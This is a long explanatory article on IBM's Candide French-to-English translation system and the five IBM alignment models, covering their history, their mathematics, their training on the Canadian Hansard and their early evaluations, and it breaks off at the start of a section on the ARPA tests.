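# IBM's Candide and the IBM alignment models: the statistical turn in machine translation

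## From hand-written rules to IBM's first statistical translations, 1949–1990

Candide was an experimental French-to-English translation system built by a group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Its core was a large set of probabilities estimated by computer from the Hansard, the official record of the Canadian Parliament, which exists in both English and French. In 1993 the group published five mathematical models for estimating such probabilities, now called IBM Models 1 to 5, or the IBM alignment models. An alignment here records which English word each French word came from. Commercial translation software of the period used handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. Systems that learn from data have since replaced it almost everywhere, so the IBM work has become evidence in the debate over what AI researchers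 call the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods fed with data and computation beat hand-built knowledge.

### Translation by rule

A typical rule-based system of the 1980s worked in three stages, which *A Survey of Machine Translation* (Slocum, 1985) calls analysis, transfer and synthesis. Analysis parses the source sentence to find each word's part of speech and its grammatical relations to the other words. Transfer replaces the words and structures of the source language with those of the target language. Synthesis puts the new words in order and gives them the right endings. Some designers tried to avoid transfer by converting every sentence into a language-neutral representation of its meaning. A group at Grenoble spent the 1960s on such a system and found that the conversion erased the clues about how to phrase the translation.

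Systran was among the first of these systems on the market. Peter Toma developed it after working on a Russian–English project at Georgetown University, and the US Air Force began using it in 1970. In 1966 the ALPAC report, from the US National Academy of Sciences, had condemned machine translation, and by late 1975 the US government was funding no projects in the field. Even so, the European Commission bought an English–French version of Systran in 1976.

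In *How Does Systran Translate?*, Pigott (1980) explained that version from his position inside the Commission. One example is the English word "lead", which can be a metal, a cable, a front position or a verb, each with its own French equivalent. Systran's analysis first went through the text from left to right, using 83 routines to determine the part of speech of every ambiguous word. A single word could need as many as 900 tests. Further programs marked off the clauses and linked verbs to their objects and nouns to their modifiers. The transfer rules could then pick a meaning. They translated "lead" as *plomb* if it stood in a list with a chemical element or a material, and as *câble* if it was a plural noun. The word "in" had some 70 dictionary entries.

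Toma (1976) stated the premise of this approach, that a translation program needs to know basically what a human translator knows. People had to write that knowledge down. Slocum reports that General Motors of Canada, a Systran customer, paid about $4 for each dictionary entry and had more than 130,000 English–French terms by 1981, while a Canadian project for aircraft manuals spent almost four hours of labor per entry. Entries also interfered with one another. One study of Systran found about three changes for the worse for every seven for the better after dictionary updates, though stricter quality control seems to have made the system more stable later. Customers still found Systran worth the money, and General Motors reported that its translators worked three to four times faster with it.

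### Weaver's idea and its eclipse

The statistical alternative was older than any of these systems. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested to Norbert Wiener of MIT that one might treat a Russian article as "really written in English" but "coded in some strange symbols". Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for that. Two years later Weaver sent some 30 acquaintances a memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), which proposed four approaches. One was to determine the meaning of an ambiguous word from the few words on either side of it. Another drew on cryptography and Claude Shannon's new mathematical theory of communication. Wartime codebreakers had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and Weaver had heard of one who recovered a Turkish message without knowing that it was in Turkish.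 Weaver thought that perfect translation was almost surely unattainable but that a process with a stated error rate was possible.

Weaver put more hope in finding the logical structure that all languages share than in this proposal. His memorandum also does not mention using a large body of text together with its translation, which IBM would later depend on.

Researchers soon set the cryptographic idea aside. According to Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, they saw that Weaver had confused decipherment with translation. The Turkish story shows the difference, since the codebreaker recovered the Turkish text, not an English translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom MIT hired in 1951 to study machine translation, warned that year against "overestimating the impact of statistical information" (quoted in Armstrong-Warwick, 1994, *Acquisition and Exploitation of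 Textual Resources for NLP*). Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM later gave a more practical explanation in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They blamed slow computers and the lack of machine-readable text, and estimated that computers had become five orders of magnitude faster since 1950. The lack of text also partly answers the decipherment objection, because a codebreaker who has thousands of coded messages alongside their English versions has a different and much easier task than Weaver's, and in 1949 nobody had such a collection in a form that a computer could read.

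### A speech group turns to translation

The people who revived the idea came from speech recognition. IBM had started a speech group in 1972 because it worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed. Frederick Jelinek came from Cornell for the summer and ended up running the group. In a 2009 speech, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he recalled that its approach followed naturally from its members' training in information theory. They treated speech as a noisy channel, where a string of words W goes in and an acoustic signal A comes out. The recognizer works back from A by looking for the W with the highest product P(A|W)P(W), where P(W) is the probability that the speaker would utter those words. A linguist in the group promised to supply "a little grammar" for P(W) but never did. At the suggestion of a colleague, John Cocke, they used trigrams instead,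 which predict each word from the two before it.

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and Robert Mercer used their after-lunch walks to look for other problems that the same methods might solve. They came up with machine translation and the stock market, and work on translation began in 1987. The group chose English as the output because its members could judge English, and French as the input because the two languages are close and the Hansard existed in both. None of them spoke French, so four signed up for a two-week immersion course.

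Their first paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, went to COLING, the international conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. Brown, Cocke and colleagues had no translations to show, since the project was less than a year old. They presented glossaries that a program had extracted from 30 million words of Hansard text, in which *rapidement*, for example, became "quickly" with probability 0.389 and "rapidly" with probability 0.147. They admitted that they could answer "the many weighty objections" to their plan only with a working machine.

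A referee raised some of those objections in a report dated 1 March 1988. The referee granted that Weaver had seen the validity of a statistical approach in 1949, but said it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The referee also wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science," and called the paper "simply beyond the scope of COLING". Jelinek introduces the report as a rejection, but the paper appears in the conference proceedings. The referee's claim about 1950 is also doubtful. The report cites an earlier book by Hutchins as its authority, but Hutchins records that Abraham Kaplan at the RAND Corporation was following up Weaver's statistical approach to ambiguous words that year.

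### The equation

By 1990 the group had a small working system, and with it a cleaner formulation. Let f be a French sentence and e any string of English words, and let Pr(e|f) be the probability that e is the right translation of f. (The 1990 paper has the letters S and T where the group's later work has e and f.) The chance of error is smallest if one picks the e with the highest Pr(e|f). By Bayes' theorem,

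Pr(e|f) = Pr(e) × Pr(f|e) / Pr(f).

The French sentence is fixed, so Pr(f) is the same for every English candidate and cannot affect their ranking. It is therefore enough to find

ê = the e that maximizes Pr(e) × Pr(f|e).

The first factor, Pr(e), is the probability that the string e occurs in English, and is called the language model. The second, Pr(f|e), is the probability that a translator would render e as f, and is called the translation model. A search program, the decoder, looks for the e with the highest product. The formula is the same as the one used in speech recognition, with different letters. Applying it to translation means pretending that the French speaker was thinking in English, and the machine's job, as Jelinek put it, is to "ferret out the speaker's original thought".

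Modeling how English turns into French, though it seems backwards, helps with translating from French because the models are crude. Bayes' theorem adds no information, and if all the probabilities were known exactly, Pr(e|f) would pick the same sentence directly. But a crude model of Pr(e|f) on its own has to match the English to the French and also concentrate its probability on good English. Applying Bayes' theorem leaves the second task to a separate model, Pr(e). The translation model, Pr(f|e), does not have to generate good French either, because the French sentence is already given and the model only has to score English candidates against it.

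Given the French sentence *Jean aime Marie*, a translation model that uses only word-for-word probabilities gives "John loves Mary" and "loves Mary John" the same score. The language model can eliminate the scrambled version but not "Mary loves John", which is equally good English, so the translation model needs some information about word positions. The 1990 version included this in a rough form, along with a probability for the number of French words that each English word produces, which the group called the word's fertility.

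The split also has a practical advantage, because a language model needs only English text, which is plentiful, while a translation model needs sentences paired with their translations. The group had not yet split the problem this way in the 1988 paper. They modeled English words as the products of French ones and left the order of the English words to a separate last stage.

Brown and colleagues tested how well a trigram model could recover word order by cutting English sentences into words and taking the arrangement the model rated most probable. Of 38 sentences with ten words or fewer, the model restored 24 exactly and put another 8 in a different order with the same meaning. The group called the rest garbage, such as "In our missions research organization has two". They had no doubt that the results would have been worse for longer sentences.

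### Three million sentence pairs

Canadian law requires Parliament to publish its proceedings in English and French. Clerks take down each speech in the speaker's language, and translators complete the two versions after the sitting. IBM obtained about 100 million words of English from these records, with the corresponding French, and extracted about three million sentence pairs. In roughly 99% of the pairs, the two sentences were translations of each other.

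IBM matched the sentences in the two long files with a statistical method based on sentence length. The 1990 paper mentions it only briefly, and *Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora* (Brown, Lai and Mercer, 1991) gives the details. The program counted the words in each sentence but ignored what they were. Long English sentences tend to have long French counterparts, and the French is about a tenth longer on average. The program assumed that a sentence in one language matches zero, one or two in the other, gave each possible grouping a probability based on the lengths, and found the most probable sequence of groupings.

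The program needed more than sentence length because missing or mislabeled parts put the two files out of step by as many as 90,000 sentences in places. It first lined up speakers' names, time stamps and similar notes, which cut the text into stretches of about ten sentences, and discarded the sections where these anchor points disagreed, about a tenth of the material. The run took ten days on an IBM mainframe and produced 2,869,041 one-to-one pairs. The group found 6 bad pairs in a random sample of 1,000. Their simulations suggested an error rate of 0.9% with the anchor points and paragraph marks, and 3.2% with length alone.

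The method could pair sentences without a dictionary, which was important because nobody could have paired three million by hand. But researchers were lucky to have the parallel text. In 1994, Armstrong-Warwick still counted the Hansard as the only parallel corpus open to researchers, which had limited most work on translation data to one language pair and one kind of text.

### The two pilot experiments

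The group's first experiment tested whether a program could learn word translations from sentence pairs alone, without being told which words corresponded. It used 40,000 pairs, about 800,000 words in each language, and kept the 9,000 most common words of each. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated how probable each possible alignment was, re-estimated the translation probabilities from the alignments weighted by their probability, and repeated the process.

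The results for common words were what a dictionary would give. "The" went to *le* with probability 0.610 and to *la* with 0.178. "Not" split almost evenly between *pas* and *ne*, and most often produced two French words, since French usually needs both. But "hear" became *bravo* with probability 0.992, while *entendre*, the ordinary French verb, got 0.005, because English-speaking members of Parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The estimates even accounted for the doubling, with one "hear" producing *bravo* and the other producing nothing. A rule-writer would probably not have thought of this translation, which is correct for the Hansard. But a system that relied on these probabilities would carry the speech habits of Canadian politicians into other kinds of text, where *bravo* would be wrong.

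The second experiment tested translation itself, with a much smaller vocabulary of 1,000 English and 1,700 French words. The group estimated the translation model from 117,000 sentence pairs that contained only these words, and the language model from 570,000 English sentences. The language model was a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before, so it was weaker than the trigram model used in the word-order test. The decoder then translated 73 new French sentences from the Hansard, and the group sorted the output into five categories.

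| Category | Sentences | Machine's English | Hansard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: same as the Hansard | 4 | These amendments are certainly necessary. | These amendments are certainly necessary. |
| Alternate: same meaning, other words | 18 | It is still very simple. | Yet it is very simple. |
| Different: a legitimate translation, but not the Hansard's meaning | 13 | I have received this request in effect. | Such a request was made. |
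| Wrong: makes sense, but does not translate the French | 11 | Let me give an example in the House. | Let me give the House one example. |
| Ungrammatical | 27 | You need of the whole benefits available. | You need all the help you can get. |

Brown and colleagues counted the first three categories as reasonable translations, for a total of 35 out of 73, or 48%. One of the researchers then corrected the faulty sentences, which took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type all the Hansard translations from scratch. On that measure, the system saved about 60% of the work.

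The authors graded their own system, and the "different" category is generous; without it the score drops to 22 of 73. The keystroke count leaves out the time a translator spends reading the French and deciding what is wrong. The sentences were also very short, averaging 26 characters (1,916 keystrokes for 73 sentences), or perhaps five or six words, while the average English sentence in the Hansard had 24 words. Still, three years after the project began, the system translated a third or half of the sentences reasonably without any hand-written rules of French grammar.

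More than a third of the output was ungrammatical, even though the language model was supposed to ensure good English. Some of the errors could have come from the decoder, which could not try every English sentence and instead extended the most promising partial translations a few words at a time. The group could check by comparing the models' score for a bad output with their score for the translator's own sentence. If the output scored lower, the search had missed a better sentence. If it scored higher, the fault was in the models, and a more thorough search would not help.

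The group had already identified several faults in the models. Two English words could not combine to produce one French word, so the models derived *aller* from "go" alone, and "to" produced nothing. The models also treated *va*, *vais* and *vont*, all forms of *aller*, as unrelated words, so what the program learned about one did not help with the others. The group was preparing a trigram language model, which reduced perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about each next word, from about 78 to about 9 on the pilot's vocabulary. The group took this as evidence that trigrams were much better and that the 1,000-word task had been easy.

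## The five alignment models of the 1993 paper

The program behind the group's 1990 glossary could handle only 9,000 words of each language. In 1993, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, described how to estimate a translation model, Pr(f|e), for nearly the whole vocabulary of the Hansard. It set out five models of increasing complexity, all of which have to deal with the fact that the Hansard pairs sentences but not words.

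If someone had marked which English word each French word came from, estimating the translation probabilities would be a matter of counting. If 800 of 1,000 marked French translations of "house" were *maison*, the estimate would be 0.8. And anyone who already had the probabilities could guess the alignments fairly well. The group had neither. Knight, in *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation*, shows that one can still make progress, using 12 sentence pairs in two invented languages, Centauri and Arcturan. A reader who finds one safe word match can rule out other matches in the same sentence, which makes new matches safe elsewhere, and ends up with a small dictionary. (The two languages are English and Spanish in disguise.)

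The re-estimation procedure from the group's 1990 pilot, called the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, does this with probabilities instead of firm decisions. Each round either raises the probability of the French half of the training data, given the English half, or leaves it unchanged.

### Model 1

Each model describes an imaginary translator who turns English into French by making random choices. In Model 1, the translator first picks a length for the French sentence, with all reasonable lengths equally likely. For each French position, the translator then picks an English word, with every position in the English sentence equally likely, and writes a French word f with probability t(f|e), where e is the English word. The English sentence also has an "empty word" in position 0 to account for French words without an English source, such as *à* in *J'applaudis à la décision* ("I applaud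 the decision").

If the English sentence has l words and the French one has m, each French word has l + 1 possible sources, so there are (l + 1)^m alignments. The probability of the French sentence is a sum over all of them:

Pr(f|e) = ε/(l + 1)^m × Σ_a Π_j t(f_j|e_a(j))

Here a(j) is the position of the English word that the j-th French word came from, and ε is a small constant for the choice of length. For two 20-word sentences the sum has 21^20 terms, or about 2.8 × 10^26, far too many to add up.

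Fortunately, the sum factors. For the pair (*la maison* | the house), without the empty word, there are four alignments:

t(la|the) t(maison|the) + t(la|the) t(maison|house) + t(la|house) t(maison|the) + t(la|house) t(maison|house)

This is the same as

[t(la|the) + t(la|house)] × [t(maison|the) + t(maison|house)].

The trick works for sentences of any length, because the source of one French word has no effect on the source of another. Model 1 therefore becomes

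Pr(f|e) = ε/(l + 1)^m × Π_j Σ_i t(f_j|e_i),

where j runs from 1 to m and i from 0 to l. The two 20-word sentences now need 20 sums of 21 terms each, or 420 terms. Brown and colleagues had not noticed this in 1990, and they give it as a reason why they had to stop at 9,000 words. The jump to a full vocabulary thus owed something to a line of algebra as well as to faster computers.

Factoring also makes the EM counts easy to compute. Each occurrence of a French word f adds a count of one, split among the English words in its sentence pair. The share for e is t(f|e) divided by the sum of t(f|e_i) over all those words. The new t(f|e) is the sum of these shares over the whole corpus, divided by the total for e over all French words.

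The sentence pairs (*la maison* | the house) and (*la fleur* | the flower) are enough to show how it works, again without the empty word. There are three French words, so every probability starts at 1/3. In the first round, each French word splits a count of 1 evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" receives 0.5 from *la* in each pair, 0.5 from *maison* and 0.5 from *fleur*. *La* contributes 1 of the total of 2, so t(la|the) rises to 0.50 and t(maison|the) falls to 0.25. "House" receives 0.5 each from *la* and *maison*, so t(la|house) and t(maison|house) are both 0.50.

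In the second round, "house" gets two thirds of the credit for *maison*, up from half, because its probability of producing *maison* is 0.50 and that of "the" is only 0.25. "Flower" likewise gets two thirds of the credit for *fleur*. The credit for *la* is still split evenly, but *la* now makes up a larger part of the total for "the", 1 unit out of 5/3, so t(la|the) rises to 0.60. In the third round, "the" also gets more than half of the credit for *la*.

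| English → French | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the → *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| the → *maison* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| house → *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| house → *maison* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, t(la|the) and t(maison|house) both approach 1.

EM never lowers the likelihood, so in general it can get stuck at a local maximum that depends on where it starts. Model 1 avoids this problem because the logarithm of its likelihood is a concave function of the translation probabilities and so has no lesser local maxima. EM reaches the global maximum from any starting point without zeros, and Brown and colleagues concluded that the initial guess did not matter for Model 1.

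Toutanova and Galley (2011) pointed out in *Why Initialization Matters for IBM Model 1* that this is slightly too strong. The likelihood has only one peak, but the peak can be flat, so different sets of probabilities can fit the data equally well. If the training data consisted of (*la maison* | the house) alone, matching *la* with "house" and *maison* with "the" would score as well as the correct solution. EM from a uniform start would leave all four probabilities at one half. Large corpora contain many words that always occur together like this. In 1.9 million English–German sentence pairs, 13% of the distinct German words had such a partner. The practical effect seems small, though. Toutanova and Galley trained Model 1 on 100,000 Hansard pairs until it converged and compared its alignments with hand-made ones. The alignment error rate, which combines wrong connections and missed ones,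 was 28.2% from a uniform start and between 28.0% and 30.1% from 20 random starts.

### Position, fertility and movement

Model 1 gives a French sentence the same probability if one shuffles its words. Model 2 adds a probability a(i|j,m,l) that the French word in position j comes from the English word in position i, given the two sentence lengths. Words near the start of one sentence can then prefer words near the start of the other. The sources of different French words are still independent, so the sum factors as before:

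Pr(f|e) = ε × Π_j Σ_i t(f_j|e_i) a(i|j,m,l)

Model 1 is the special case where every a(i|j,m,l) equals 1/(l + 1).

In both models, the number of French words that an English word produces is a side effect of the other choices. Model 3 gives each English word its own fertility probabilities, n(φ|e). The imaginary translator now goes through the English sentence, picks a number φ for each word, picks that many French words, and finally puts each in a position j with a distortion probability d(j|i,m,l). The empty word occasionally contributes an extra French word, which goes into any free position. Leaving that aside, the probability of a French sentence together with one alignment is

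Pr(f,a|e) = Π_i φ_i! n(φ_i|e_i) × Π_j t(f_j|e_a(j)) d(j|a(j),m,l).

The factorial is there because the translator can reach the same result in several ways. If "cheap" produces *bon marché*, the translator could have chosen either French word first.

With fertility, the sum over alignments no longer factors into a separate term for each French word, because whether "not" is a likely source for *pas* depends on how many other French words already come from "not". Brown and colleagues settled for a sum over likely alignments. Their program starts with the best alignment under Model 2, which is easy to find, and tries moving one French word to a new source or swapping the sources of two French words. It keeps the best change and repeats until nothing improves the score, then collects counts from the resulting alignment and every alignment one such change away. To avoid overlooking likely alignments,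 it also repeats the search for every possible connection between two words, holding that connection fixed. Because the counts are only approximate, EM's guarantee of steady improvement no longer strictly holds.

Model 3 also moves each word independently, so it gives a very low probability to a long phrase shifting as a unit. In Model 4, the position of the first French word from an English word depends on where the output of the previous productive English word landed. Any further French words from the same English word must follow to the right, at distances with their own probabilities. A separate table for every pair of words would be enormous, so the group automatically sorted each vocabulary into 50 classes and estimated the distances for classes. After training, a word from the class of *développement* had a 0.80 probability of standing one place before the output of a word like "government's",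 and a 0.02 probability of standing one place after it. French puts the possessor second, and the model learned this without a rule. It also gave *pas* a 0.68 probability of coming two places after the preceding French word from the same English word, which leaves room for the verb in *ne … pas*.

Models 3 and 4 waste probability on arrangements that are not strings of words, a flaw the group called deficiency. Both models can put two words in the second position and none in the first, and Model 4 can even place words outside the sentence. Model 5 modifies Model 4 by keeping track of the vacant positions and placing words only in those. It ignores the class of the preceding English word, which keeps the number of parameters down. It is also slow, because changing one connection can alter the vacancies for all the later words, and the program must recalculate the whole alignment.

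In *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (2003), Och and Ney tested all five models on 1.47 million Hansard sentence pairs, with small modifications to Models 3 and 4. They also tried replacing Model 2 in the training sequence with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which predicts the English source of each French word from that of the previous French word.

| Model | What it adds | Sum over alignments | Deficient | Alignment error, IBM sequence | Alignment error, HMM instead of Model 2 |
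|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word translation | Exact | No | 25.9% | – |
| 2 | Position | Exact | No | 19.5% | – |
| 3 | Fertility | Approximate | Yes | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| 4 | Relative placement, word classes | Approximate | Yes | 14.1% | 9.3–9.4% |
| 5 | Vacant positions | Approximate | No | – | 9.4–9.6% |

Each addition up to Model 4 reduced the error. Model 5 did no better than Model 4 on this corpus, although it is the only one of the last three models without the flaw. Starting Model 4's training from a better predecessor lowered its error by almost five percentage points. Och and Ney concluded that training that passes through Model 2 ends at a poor local maximum. Word classes lowered the error only from 8.9% to 8.7% in a model that combined Model 4 with the HMM.

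### The training run

The group never intended anyone to train Model 5 from scratch. To get starting estimates for each new model, the program calculates alignment probabilities with the previous model but collects the counts that the new one needs. Model 2 has no fertility table, for example, but the program can use its alignments to estimate how often "not" produces two French words, and Model 3 starts from that estimate.

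For the 1993 run, Brown and colleagues used 1,778,620 pairs of Hansard sentences, each at most 30 words long. They kept every word that occurred at least twice, which gave them 42,005 English and 58,016 French words, and replaced the others with a marker for unknown words. Training took 12 iterations. Model 1 supplied the alignment probabilities in the first, Model 2 in the next six, Model 3 in the eighth and Model 5 in the last four. The program used Model 4 only to find likely alignments for Model 5.

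Model 1 does not reach its maximum likelihood in one iteration, so the group's argument that the starting point was harmless does not really apply to its own run. A single iteration from a uniform start mostly measures which words occur together, which is roughly what the group's 1988 program did. Och and Ney tracked Model 1 by iteration and found that its alignments were worse than those from a simple co-occurrence score after the first iteration, but better from the second on. In the IBM run, this improvement had to come from the later iterations, which used Model 2.

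A full table of translation probabilities would have had 2.4 billion entries. But only about 25 million of the possible word pairs, or 1%, occurred in the same sentence pair, and the program could ignore the rest. After each iteration it also stopped storing individual values for the smallest probabilities. By the end 1,658,364 individual values were left, an average of 39 French words for each English word. The program ran in less than 100 megabytes of memory, which the authors said would have seemed extravagant a few years earlier but was by then available in a personal workstation.

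Perplexity, here the model's uncertainty about each French word given the English sentence, started at 71,550. This is more than the number of words in the French vocabulary because it includes uncertainty about sentence length. Perplexity fell to 203 after one iteration and to 45 by the last iteration with Model 2, jumped to 124 with Model 3, then fell to 39 with Model 5 and finally to 30.65. It jumped because Model 3 gives most of its probability to impossible arrangements, which leaves less for real sentences, and not because the model explains the French less well. Model 5 removes that penalty. These figures were measured on the training sentences, so they show that the training worked as intended but are little evidence of how the models would perform on new text.

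### What the models learned and missed

The entries for three English words show what came out of the run.

| English word | Most probable French words | Number of French words produced |
|---|---|---|
| not | *ne* 0.497, *pas* 0.442, *non* 0.029 | two 0.735, none 0.154, one 0.107 |
| farmers | *agriculteurs* 0.442, *les* 0.418, *cultivateurs* 0.046 | two 0.731, one 0.228, none 0.039 |
| nodding | *signe* 0.164, *la* 0.123, *tête* 0.097, *oui* 0.086 | four 0.342, three 0.293, two 0.167, one 0.163 |

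"Farmers" produces *les* because French often needs an article where English has none. "Nodding" has no one-word equivalent, so its entry mixes words from several phrases, such as *faire signe que oui* and *hocher la tête*. The models generate the French words for each English word independently of one another. If "farmers" produces two words, the figures in the table give a probability of about 0.37 to *les* and *agriculteurs* together, and about the same to getting either word twice. This would be absurd in a program that wrote French, but it does much less harm here because the French is already given.

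The alignments of whole sentences were often impressive. Model 5 connected "starred" to the right four words, *marquées de un astérisque*, even though training had started with every French word equally likely. In *Il me semble faire signe que oui* ("It seems to me that he is nodding"), it connected "nodding" to all of *faire signe que oui*, while the earlier models had connected it to only parts of the phrase. But Model 5 also connected *Il* to "It", whereas Model 1 had correctly connected it to "he". In the models that take account of position, "he" was too far away from *Il* for that connection.

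Brown and colleagues argued that such alignments were inherent in the Hansard data, since their program was given only a way to divide text into words and sentences. This is nearly right, but the program also expanded *qu'* to *que* and split *des* into *de* and *les*, which takes a little knowledge of French. More importantly, the researchers had chosen to model fertility and relative position, and Och and Ney's error rates suggest that these choices mattered. The group had replaced hand-written facts about particular words with a few general assumptions about translation.

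The group acknowledged that some of the assumptions were plainly wrong. As in 1990, English words could not combine to produce a French one, a particular problem for idioms. A boat left "high and dry" is *échoué* in French and a person is left *en plan*, and neither translation follows from the three English words taken separately. Allowing multi-word units would have meant choosing among 1.7 billion possible pairs of English words and 74 trillion triples. The group proposed searching Model 5's alignments for sequences with unexpected translations.

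The models also treated the forms of a verb as unrelated words. *Manger* ("to eat") has 39 forms, but only 13 occurred in almost 29 million words of French. More parliamentary text would have helped only slowly, because members of Parliament seldom discuss eating. The authors planned to add an analysis of word endings, which they expected to cut the French vocabulary by about half and the English by a fifth.

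Deficiency causes a problem in translation, although it is harmless when aligning two known sentences. The longer an English sentence is, the smaller the share of probability the models give to well-formed French. When the decoder compares English candidates for the same French sentence, it therefore scores the long ones too low and tends to choose output that is too short. Model 5 has the same bias, because it still gives most of its probability to French in a nonsensical order. As a stopgap, the group multiplied Pr(f|e) by a constant, chosen by trial, once for every English word.

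Rare words also caused trouble. If a word occurs only a few times, EM can improve its score by making it the source of whatever else in those sentences is hard to explain. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues called such words garbage collectors in a companion paper, *But Dictionaries Are Data Too* (1993). When the model was trained on the Hansard alone, "tundra" produced *toundra* with a probability of only 0.233. It most often produced three French words, and had a 16% chance of producing nine. The group then added the HarperCollins Robert French Dictionary to the training data, treating each entry as a translation that a lexicographer had seen at least once. The probability of *toundra* rose to 0.665, and the probability of producing a single word rose from 0.144 to 0.855.

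Hand-built knowledge could therefore still help when data were scarce, and Och and Ney later measured how much. With 500 Hansard sentence pairs, a bilingual dictionary reduced the alignment error of their best model from 25.9% to 22.7%. With 1.47 million pairs, it reduced the error from 8.7% to 8.3%.

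## Candide as a working system and its tests against Systran, 1992–1994

The five alignment models treated *parle* and *parlent* as unrelated words, and they had trouble where French and English word order differed. The group therefore simplified the text before translating it. *Analysis, Statistical Transfer, and Synthesis in Machine Translation* (1992), by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, describes a version of Candide that rewrites French as "intermediate French", translates that into intermediate English, and then restores ordinary English. These are the three stages of a rule-based system, except that the second uses statistics.

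### Rewriting the sentence

Candide first divides a French sentence into shorter phrases, where it can, and ignores any alignment that crosses their boundaries. It then replaces names, such as *Grande Bretagne*, and numbers with generic markers. Rules translate these separately, and Candide inserts the English versions once the rest of the sentence is translated. The program also corrects obvious spelling errors and lowercases letters that are capitalized only because they start a sentence.

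Next, a statistical program labels each word with its part of speech, and Candide uses the labels to reduce words to their basic forms. In *Nous en mangeons rarement* ("We rarely eat any"), *mangeons* becomes the infinitive *manger*, preceded by a marker for the first person plural present tense. What Candide learns from one form of the verb therefore helps with all the others. *Rarement* splits into *rare* and an adverb ending, and the pronoun *en* moves behind the verb.

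Other rules make the two languages look more alike. *Ne … pas* becomes a single word, and a French question gets the word order of a statement, plus a marker. The English half of the training data goes through similar changes. "My aunt's pen" becomes "pen 's my aunt" with a dummy article in front, which matches *le stylo de ma tante* word for word. Candide must be able to undo all the English changes because it first produces intermediate English.

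Brown and colleagues pointed out that none of these steps could add information to a sentence. Some discarded information, such as the gender of adjectives. The steps were meant to make information available to models that use only a few words at a time. For example, one step moved English adverbs after the verb, so that the subject and verb more often fell within the three words of a trigram.

All this took a lot of human labor. The program had a list of several thousand character sequences to treat as single words, and another of 12,937 surnames and 3,717 first names. The group went through the 40,000 most frequent English words to decide which had a fixed pattern of capitals. The part-of-speech program learned from about 1.7 million English words that people working under Geoffrey Leech at Lancaster University had labeled by hand, and from about 1.3 million French words that IBM's Paris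 center had collected and labeled. It labeled 94% of English words and 93% of French words correctly. Many of the rules were less reliable. Candide found and undid question order about 80% of the time in French and 40% in English, and joined *ne* to its partner about 75% of the time.

### Finding the English

Berger, Brown and colleagues described the rest of the process in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (1994). The decoder builds the intermediate English from left to right, one word at a time, and keeps a ranked list of partial translations. The decoder can account for the French words in any order, which makes the search much harder than in speech recognition. A translation is complete when it accounts for every French word.

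The ranking at this stage uses the fifth alignment model and a trigram language model. The training text contained 75,349,888 different trigrams, but 53,737,350 of them occurred only once, so any new sentence was likely to contain some that had never occurred. Candide therefore blended four estimates of the probability of each English word e_k:

Pr(e_k | e_k−2 e_k−1) = λ₃ T(e_k | e_k−2 e_k−1) + λ₂ B(e_k | e_k−1) + λ₁ U(e_k) + λ₀/|E|

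T is how often the word followed the previous two words in the training text, B is how often it followed the previous one, and U is how often it occurred. |E| is the size of the English vocabulary, and the weights λ add up to 1. So a word that never followed a particular pair of words still gets some probability.

This first search produces the 140 best candidates. Candide then tries deleting, inserting and replacing single words in them, and ranks the enlarged set again with two finer models: a translation model that takes context into account and a language model based on link grammar. The five alignment models ignore context, so they give "run" the same French translations in "run the program" and "run the race". The context-sensitive model starts with a large pool of yes-or-no questions about a word's context and selects the few that best predict its translation. Training took so much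 computation that the group built such models for only the 2,000 most common English words. The link grammar model can connect words that are too far apart for a trigram. The winning candidate goes on to synthesis, which turns it into ordinary English.

For this version, the group trained the alignment models on 2,205,733 sentence pairs, mostly from the Hansard. The training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen IBM workstations, or ten days if all fifteen ran continuously. Only 5% of the system's errors came from the search and the rest came from the models, so a more thorough search would have made little difference. More computing power could still have helped to train better models.

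### Two in-house tests

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of the rewriting by comparing the new system with a simpler one that only divided the text into words. They trained both on the same data and had each translate 100 Hansard sentences, the same set for both, none longer than ten words. The simpler system produced 39 acceptable translations and the new one 60. Rewriting had reduced the French vocabulary from 57,802 to 31,115 items and the English from 40,809 to 33,041.

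The researchers said they judged a transformation purely by whether it improved the system. But they had not tested the transformations one at a time, because each test would have meant retraining the models, and they admitted that they could not say which was the most valuable. One of the new steps was statistical and did not use grammar rules. A program had sorted the uses of 1,000 common words in each language into senses, according to how translators had rendered them. It could distinguish *prendre* in *prendre ma propre voiture* ("take my own car") from *prendre* in *prendre ma propre décision* ("make my own decision"). The 21 additional sentences are therefore the combined result of grammar rules, hand-labeled text and more statistics.

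A separate series of tests used 100 Hansard sentences of up to 15 words. The 1992 system translated 45 of them correctly and the 1993 system 62. These figures are not comparable with the 39 and 60, because the sentences could be longer. *Candide*, DellaPietra and DellaPietra's summary of the project, mentions many changes made in that year, including larger vocabularies, revised tables of word endings, better rules for names and numbers, the two finer models and more training text. In both series, the group graded its own system on short sentences from the same source as its training text.

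### The ARPA evaluations

ARPA (now DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, gave Candide a harder test. ARPA had begun a machine translation program in 1991 and sponsored Candide and two other projects, Pangloss for Spanish and Lingstat for Japanese. It also invited commercial systems as benchmarks, including Systran for French.

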